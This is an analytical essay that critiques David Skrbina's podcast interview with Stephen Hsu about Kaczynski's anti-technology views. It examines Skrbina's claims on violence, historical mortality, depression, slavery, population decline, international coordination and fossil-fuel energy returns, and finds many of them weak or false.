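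The bombings led to publication, and a historian could say so without approving of them. Skrbina, however, uses this fact to make Kaczynski's killings look better than the soldiers', which gives Kaczynski moral credit for the publicity. His last claim is also implausible, since people are appalled even by bombers who achieve nothing.

It isn't clear that Kaczynski succeeded in drawing attention to his ideas. In 2010 Skrbina himself complained that during the trial "one rarely heard anything of these arguments". The public radio station KUOW said in its introduction to *Pen Pals With The Unabomber*, a programme about the correspondence, that Kaczynski had mostly failed to draw attention to his manifesto, because his appearance and habits distracted the press.

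### Did Kaczynski advocate violence?

When Hsu's co-host, Corey, said that Kaczynski had advocated violence, Skrbina objected that Kaczynski "never advocates violence, ever". He said that Kaczynski had acted violently but that none of his writings recommended violence.

Paragraph 4 of the manifesto gives Skrbina some support. In it, Kaczynski calls for a revolution against the industrial system that "may or may not make use of violence" and might be sudden or take decades. Paragraph 96 is much harder to explain. Writing in the name of his supposed group, Kaczynski says "we've had to kill people" to get their message before the public with some chance of making a lasting impression. He doesn't tell readers to do the same, but he presents killing as a necessary means to a good end. Since *Technological Slavery* includes the manifesto, this passage also counts against Skrbina's assurance in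 the introduction that the book does not discuss violence "except very indirectly".

Kaczynski goes further in *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016). Moen reports that the book tells revolutionaries to be ready to die and to act without scruples, whatever the consequences, even at the risk of nuclear war. His suggested models include early Christian martyrs, al-Qaeda, suicide bombers and the assassins of the Russian Revolution. The book had been out for more than two years when Hsu announced the Skrbina interview in a blog post, *Manifold Episode #7* (2019). Skrbina's statement is false in the ordinary sense of "advocate", and could be defended only if the word meant directly instructing someone to commit a particular violent act.

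### Could killing be justified?

Hsu then asked whether anyone who accepted Kaczynski's thesis could still condemn the killings. He imagined North America under Nazi occupation, where many people would excuse a resistance fighter's violence even if some bystanders died. If technology threatens to destroy humanity, he asked, wasn't Kaczynski's case similar?

Skrbina said it was "an open question, and I guess we don't know yet". He said that, in principle, if killing some people saved the planet and most of humanity, one might look back on it as an ethical trade-off. He called this a standard utilitarian argument, which judges actions by their total consequences, but said that neither he nor Kaczynski had made it and that he knew of nobody who defended it. He said most reasonable thinkers would reply that "it's not come to that point, we have time yet to act". He proposed non-violent retrenchment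 instead.

Hsu's position was fairly similar. He said that if he were as convinced of the thesis as Skrbina seemed to be, he would conclude that killing was justified, but that he was much less confident in it. Many philosophers who reject utilitarianism also accept that a large enough catastrophe could override the ban on killing, so Skrbina's concession is not extreme in itself. But he applied it to actual murders, and by leaving open whether they were justified, he weakened his claim to have nothing to say about the crimes.

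He also left out the condition that a killing meant to save humanity must have a good chance of doing so. There is no sign that the bombings slowed technology. Kaczynski was badly placed to claim otherwise, because he argued in *Anti-Tech Revolution* that no society can predict its own development far into the future. Moen uses this argument to question Kaczynski's forecasts, and it equally undermines any calculation that a murder today will save lives decades from now.

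Skrbina's stated reason for rejecting violence is that there is still time. But he expects the danger to grow, and he told Hsu that the case for "dramatic action" could become stronger as catastrophe approached, so this reason gets weaker as his predictions come true. His own programme offers a firmer one. Retrenchment needs something like a worldwide consensus, and people are less likely to join a movement they associate with murder.

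## Is a return to the technology of 1200 desirable or possible?

Skrbina told Hsu that during the century of retrenchment, nations would stop developing new technology and withdraw what they had, each on a timescale that suited it. He thinks this pace would make the change "relatively benign", but he did not say which technologies should go first. Europeans in 1200 had ploughs, watermills, iron tools, sailing ships and handwritten books. They had no printing presses or mechanical clocks, and Italian craftsmen made the first spectacles about eighty years later.

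Skrbina is not certain that 1200 is far enough back. When Hsu mentioned that early farmers were shorter and had worse teeth than hunter-gatherers, Skrbina replied that the technology of 1200 "may not be sufficient" and that a pre-agricultural life might be the best people can do. This is a large concession, because before farming the Earth supported perhaps ten million people at most. It also makes 1200 look arbitrary, because if people suffer from no longer living as hunter-gatherers, medieval serfs did too.

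Kaczynski made a similar point in an August 2004 letter to Skrbina, published in *Technological Slavery* (2010). He argued that most people would prefer hunting and gathering to ploughing and threshing, and that preindustrial farming societies suffered epidemics, famines and exploitation by landowners. But even he did not expect the whole world to give up farming, since no ideology would persuade people to starve when they could plant crops.

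Critics often call such proposals romantic. In his introduction to Kaczynski's book, Skrbina responds to the common retort that opponents of technology want everyone to live in a cave. He answers that people need only decide what level of technology to use. He also says he will not idealise primitive life, which was hard and sometimes cruel. He is less careful to avoid idealising the societies he would like people to imitate.

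### Death and disease

Hsu asked whether people would be happier after retrenchment if their children died of whooping cough at age five. Skrbina replied that technology had produced many modern ills, including cancer, obesity and antibiotic-resistant infections, so a simpler system would remove many of them. He admitted that other diseases would return and that it "remains to be seen" whether people would gain or lose overall.

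Antibiotic resistance is a poor example for Skrbina to use. Doctors fear it because it makes antibiotics ineffective against some infections, and a society without antibiotics would have lost those treatments for every bacterial infection.

The record on child mortality is worse for his case. In pre-industrial societies, about a quarter of babies died in their first year, and nearly half of all children died before adulthood. Today about 4 per cent of children die before age five. Moen notes in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that average life expectancy at birth has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, and he credits much of the increase to fertilisers, farm machinery, sewers, chlorinated water, antibiotics and vaccines.

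Skrbina could fairly reply that people would keep their knowledge. They would still know to boil water, wash their hands, and give water, salt and sugar to a child with diarrhoea. After retrenchment, many people would again die of the things that killed people in the Middle Ages, but this knowledge could prevent some of those deaths.

Hsu's co-host, Corey, then raised Steven Pinker's argument that people now live longer and kill one another less. Skrbina replied that the world had about 400 million people in 1200 and has nearly 8 billion now, so total death and suffering has "undoubtedly increased".

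Totals are misleading here because they depend on the size of the population as well as on each person's risk. If one person in 1,000 dies violently each year in a population of 400 million, there are 400,000 deaths. If the population grows to 8 billion and the risk falls to one in 20,000, there are still 400,000 deaths, although each person is twenty times safer. Homicide rates in England seem to have fallen by a similar factor. Historians who have studied English coroners' records put the rate around 1300 at roughly 20 per 100,000 people a year, compared with about 1 today. These estimates are uncertain, and modern surgeons save many victims who would once have died, but few historians doubt that the rate has fallen greatly.

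Even the total number of children who die each year has probably fallen. A population of 400 million with medieval birth rates would have had about 16 million births a year, and around 7 million of those children would have died before the age of fifteen. Today, fewer than 6 million children under fifteen die each year worldwide.

Hsu pointed out that Pinker's claim is about the risk to each person. Skrbina then changed his argument, saying that nobody would ever get hurt in a perfect prison, but everyone would be enslaved. He added that the risk of a global catastrophe made technology "a complete loss, no matter what the short-term statistics would be".

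The second point is stronger. Falling homicide rates don't measure the risk of a disaster that has not happened yet. If advanced technology carried a yearly risk of one in a thousand of killing everyone, the expected toll would be 8 million deaths a year, more than the number of children who now die each year. Nobody knows the real risk, but a reader who thinks it is high has a reason to accept some of the losses of retrenchment. That reader could also try to ban only the few most dangerous technologies and keep useful ones such as sewers.

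### Freedom and depression

The prison image is about freedom, but in 1200 a large share of English peasants were legally unfree. They could not leave the manor without their lord's permission and owed him labour on his land. A defender of Skrbina needs a sense of "freedom" in which these peasants were freer than a modern office worker.

Kaczynski argued in his letters that modern people have great freedom in matters without practical consequences, such as which films to watch or where to go on holiday, but almost none over life-and-death issues, which large organisations control. He thought one could make a strong case that medieval peasants had more of the freedom "that really counts". The distinction is useful because a person can have many choices but little power. But peasants could do very little to prevent their children's deaths, which were as serious a matter as any they faced.

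Skrbina's main evidence of psychological harm is depression. He told Hsu that about 10 per cent of Americans take antidepressants, while in the ancient world depression was "unknown" and the Greeks had no word for it. The figure is roughly right, if anything low, but the claim about the Greeks is wrong. Greek physicians wrote of *melancholia*, and one of the aphorisms attributed to Hippocrates uses the term for long-lasting fear or sadness. The ancient condition does not exactly match the modern diagnosis, but it is close enough to show that the Greeks recognized sadness could be an illness.

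When Corey objected, Skrbina softened his claim a little, saying it was hard to prove either way. In 2010 he had made the weaker, more defensible claim that such illnesses were "rarely seen" in ancient times. Kaczynski took the same view in a letter of November 2004, citing a scholar named Harris, who had found almost no references to anything like depression in classical texts. He also cited an anthropologist who looked for depression among the Kaluli of New Guinea and found none. But he admitted that he was "on shaky ground" and that depression and suicide occurred among some Arctic hunters.

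Nobody surveyed the mental health of ancient Athens, and a small group of educated men wrote most of its surviving books, so historians cannot compare its rate of depression with a modern one. Prescriptions are a poor measure of change even in recent decades, because they also rise when doctors recognise an illness more often and when patients are more willing to ask for help. Skrbina's comparison therefore cannot establish that modern life makes people more depressed, though it may well do so.

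### Could Athens have done without slaves?

Skrbina told Hsu that ancient Athens had only simple machines and four or five metals, yet reached an extremely high level of culture. When Hsu objected that Athens was an aristocratic society built on slavery, Skrbina called slavery "an incidental product of that time". He cited Socrates, a poor stonemason who became the greatest thinker of his age.

Historians disagree about how far Athens depended on slaves. Their estimates of the enslaved share of the population run from about 15 to 40 per cent, and some think that free farmers grew most of the food. But slavery was more than "incidental". Thousands of slaves dug the silver at Laurion that paid for the Athenian fleet, and slaves worked in most crafts and in many homes. Aristotle himself connected slavery with technology, writing in the *Politics* that if shuttles could weave on their own, masters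 would have no need of slaves.

Socrates does show that a person can do philosophy with very little money. But he had rich friends, and Plato, an aristocrat, wrote most of the dialogues that made Socrates famous.

Skrbina is right that a society with simple tools could have thinkers without owning slaves. The harder problem is that it could support only a small number of them. Farmers with only animals and hand tools produce little surplus food, so most people would have to work on the land, including most of those who now read philosophy for pleasure.

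### Would anyone choose it?

Corey pointed out that most people, if asked, would refuse to live a thousand years ago, though many would like to live in the future. Skrbina replied that the masses tend to see the benefits of technology and miss its costs, and that on this issue "you don't survey the masses".

A majority can be wrong about what is good for it, but Skrbina is willing to cite a survey when it supports him. In his reply to Campbell and Lipkin, he cited one from 2005 that counted 51 per cent of North Americans as "technological pessimists". He said in 2010 that this group included people who were merely indifferent to technology. Public opinion also matters to his plan whoever is right, because a programme that needs a global consensus for a century cannot succeed if most people reject it.

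Corey also offered some evidence for Skrbina's side. In colonial North America, white settlers captured by Native Americans often refused to come home, while Native captives of the settlers usually wanted to leave. Kaczynski had made a similar point, citing the historian James Axtell. This suggests that some people prefer a close, fairly equal community to a richer one. But the settlers who stayed did not have to give up antibiotics, since colonial doctors had none, and the societies they chose to join were quite unlike the Europe of 1200.

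Skrbina told Hsu that the burden of proof lies on those who want to press ahead with technology, and that retrenchment is "the obvious case which has all the evidence in its favor". Moments earlier he had said that technology's overall effect on health remained to be seen.

Skrbina reasonably expects people who want to build something new that could kill millions to show first that it is safe. But retrenchment would also be an enormous experiment on people who had not agreed to it, so he should have to show that it is safe too. His principle supports halting risky new technologies much better than it supports removing old ones, such as vaccines, whose effects are well known.

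### The number of people

Neither Skrbina nor Hsu worked out what retrenchment would mean for the size of the population, but a simple calculation gives an idea. Suppose that the technology of 1200 could feed no more people than it did then. The population would have to fall from 8 billion to 400 million, or to one-twentieth, within a century:

(400 million ÷ 8 billion)^(1/100) ≈ 0.970

This is a fall of about 3 per cent a year, starting with a loss of some 240 million people in the first year. To do this through low birth rates alone, women worldwide would need to average about 0.8 children, roughly the recent rate in South Korea, which is among the lowest in the world. Even if this began at once and continued for a hundred years, the fall would be a little too slow, because many people today are young. Each generation would be about two-fifths the size of the one before, so fewer and fewer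 workers would have to support the old while also giving up their machines.

A world that returned to the technology of 1200 could probably support more people than lived then, because it could keep crops and knowledge that people lacked. In 1200, farmers outside the Americas had no potatoes or maize, and nobody understood soil nutrients or the causes of disease. The world supported about a billion people in 1800, when farmers had almost no powered machinery. If a world with the technology of 1200 could do the same, the population would need to fall by about 2 per cent a year, and women would need to have about 1.1 children each.

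Skrbina once suggested to Kaczynski that reducing the population might help their cause. Kaczynski replied in August 2004 that trying this would be futile, because campaigns against population growth had failed in the 1960s and 1970s and even the Chinese government had had very limited success. Kaczynski was too pessimistic about birth rates, which have more than halved worldwide since the 1960s. But that fall owes much to reliable contraception, most of which depends on modern industry.

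### The country that keeps its machines

Hsu's main practical objection was that a society that gave up technology while its rivals kept theirs would be "probably done for". A simple game illustrates the problem. Two countries each choose whether to keep or give up their technology, and a higher score means a better result for that country.

| | B keeps its technology | B gives it up |
|---|---|---|
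| A keeps its technology | A scores 2, B scores 2 | A scores 4, B scores 0 |
| A gives it up | A scores 0, B scores 4 | A scores 3, B scores 3 |

The scores are based on the assumption that Skrbina is right and that both countries would be better off if both retrenched. Even so, each does better by keeping its technology, whatever the other does. If B keeps its technology, A scores 2 by keeping its own and 0 by giving it up. If B gives up its technology, A scores 4 by keeping its own and 3 by giving it up too. So both keep their technology and score 2 each.

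Japan shows what can happen to a country that gives up a technology while others keep it. After its long retreat from firearms, it had to open its ports when American steam warships arrived in 1853. Moen reports in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Kaczynski also saw a problem with giving up fossil fuels, since countries that do so leave more of them for their competitors.

Skrbina replied to Hsu that countries that pressed ahead would not get "a free ride", because they would suffer disasters and psychological stress of their own. He added that the other countries could protect their economies with laws and trade barriers, in addition to the mutual checks and penalties he proposed.

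If these measures worked, they would change the payoffs. Suppose that penalties and accidents cut the score for being the only country to keep technology from 4 to 2.5. Each country would then do best to give technology up if the other did too. But a country that retrenched while the other did not would still score 0, so it would need to be at least 80 per cent sure that the other would retrench. Verification could provide some of that confidence, though the real world has nearly 200 countries, not two.

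Hsu and Corey objected that enforcement needs the technology that everyone is supposed to give up. Hsu imagined a world that had scrapped its satellites and so could not see a small group in North Korea building missiles. Skrbina replied that nuclear disarmament also proceeds by gradual, verified steps. This is a fair precedent for the early stages, since the number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But the countries that made most of those cuts kept enough weapons to deter cheating, and they used satellites to watch each other. The last steps of retrenchment would be the most dangerous, because a small group with old weapons could threaten everyone else.

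Skrbina told Hsu in 2019 that the near-catastrophe he expects to come first might kill hundreds of thousands or even millions of people. A year later the COVID-19 pandemic killed many millions. Governments responded with new vaccines, and people moved much of their work and schooling online. Skrbina can say that the pandemic does not count, because the public did not blame technology for it. But the response to the pandemic suggests that frightened people look first for better technology.

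### Kaczynski's case against gradual reform

Kaczynski criticised gradual change from the opposite side. He wrote his letters to Skrbina about a decade before *The Metaphysics of Technology*, so he was answering earlier suggestions, not the hundred-year plan. Skrbina and an unnamed colleague had suggested that people would restrict technology as it became necessary. They cited four problems that societies had already brought under control: slavery, political oppression, poor sanitation and pollution.

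Kaczynski replied that slavery and political oppression had lasted for thousands of years and had ended partly through war, when economic conditions changed. He said sanitation improved because epidemics harmed the industrial system as well as people, and he thought pollution was far from solved. He concluded that reform generally succeeds only when it benefits both the system and people.

Kaczynski based this on a theory of what he called natural selection among societies, in which those that put power and efficiency first expand, and the others must copy them or fall behind. When Skrbina suggested in 2005 that people should look for an optimum level of technology, Kaczynski compared the choice to a light switch, which is either on or off. He wrote that even if people could agree on the best level, they "would have no means of applying that conclusion in the real world".

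His letter of March 2005 listed many further obstacles. Some of his acquaintances thought the car was a curse but drove one anyway, because giving it up alone would make their lives much harder and change nothing. He added that people put off dealing with distant dangers until it is too late, and that they cannot change one part of a complex society without disturbing the rest. He considered nuclear weapons the easiest test, since almost everyone would be better off without them, yet he saw "almost no progress" after sixty years.

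He overstated this last point, because by 2005 governments had already dismantled more than half of the warheads that existed at the peak. The treaty that protects the ozone layer is a better counterexample. Since 1987 governments have phased out nearly all the chemicals it covers, partly by restricting trade with countries that had not joined, and Skrbina has a much similar scheme in mind. But manufacturers had substitutes to sell, which retrenchment would not offer, so the treaty also fits Kaczynski's rule that reform works when it suits the system.

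In October 2004 Kaczynski conceded that human will had changed which societies prosper, which helps Skrbina's case. He wrote that Western European nations had made war among themselves a losing strategy, because the others would unite to defeat any aggressor. A global agreement with penalties would work in the same way, although Kaczynski thought the necessary consensus was very hard to reach.

### Would technology grow back?

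Skrbina's answer to the fear that people would rebuild their machines depends on the surface deposits of coal and oil being gone. He also told Hsu that extracting the remaining fuel takes more and more energy, and that within a few decades it would take more energy than the fuel yielded.

Engineers measure this with a ratio called energy return on investment, the energy a fuel provides divided by the energy spent on getting it. At a ratio of 1, extraction gains nothing. The share left over for other uses is

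1 − 1 ÷ (energy return)

so a ratio of 20 leaves 95 per cent, a ratio of 10 leaves 90 per cent, and a ratio of 5 still leaves 80 per cent. Returns on oil and gas have fallen as companies turn to harder deposits. But most estimates at the well are still above 10, and even those that include refining and delivery are well above 1. Nothing in these figures suggests that fossil fuels will stop paying for themselves in the next few decades.

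Skrbina is also wrong that the surface coal is gone. Open-pit mines still produce a large share of the world's supply, and known reserves would last for more than a century at the present rate. Hsu added that people could cut down trees to fuel blast furnaces, and that the Chinese made a great deal of iron long before modern industry. Forests would not grow back fast enough for charcoal to support steelmaking on today's scale, but it could support a small industry, which could then dig for coal.

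Hsu concluded that a retrenched world would need to strictly enforce a ban on innovation, perhaps with violence. Skrbina answered "conceivably", but said that rebuilding would take centuries and that people living then would have to decide for themselves. His answer is reasonable if the aim is to get through the next fifty years. But it means the programme would only delay the return of advanced technology. The delay may also be shorter than he expects, because the sooner people retrenched, the more coal they would leave in the ground for anyone who wanted to start again.
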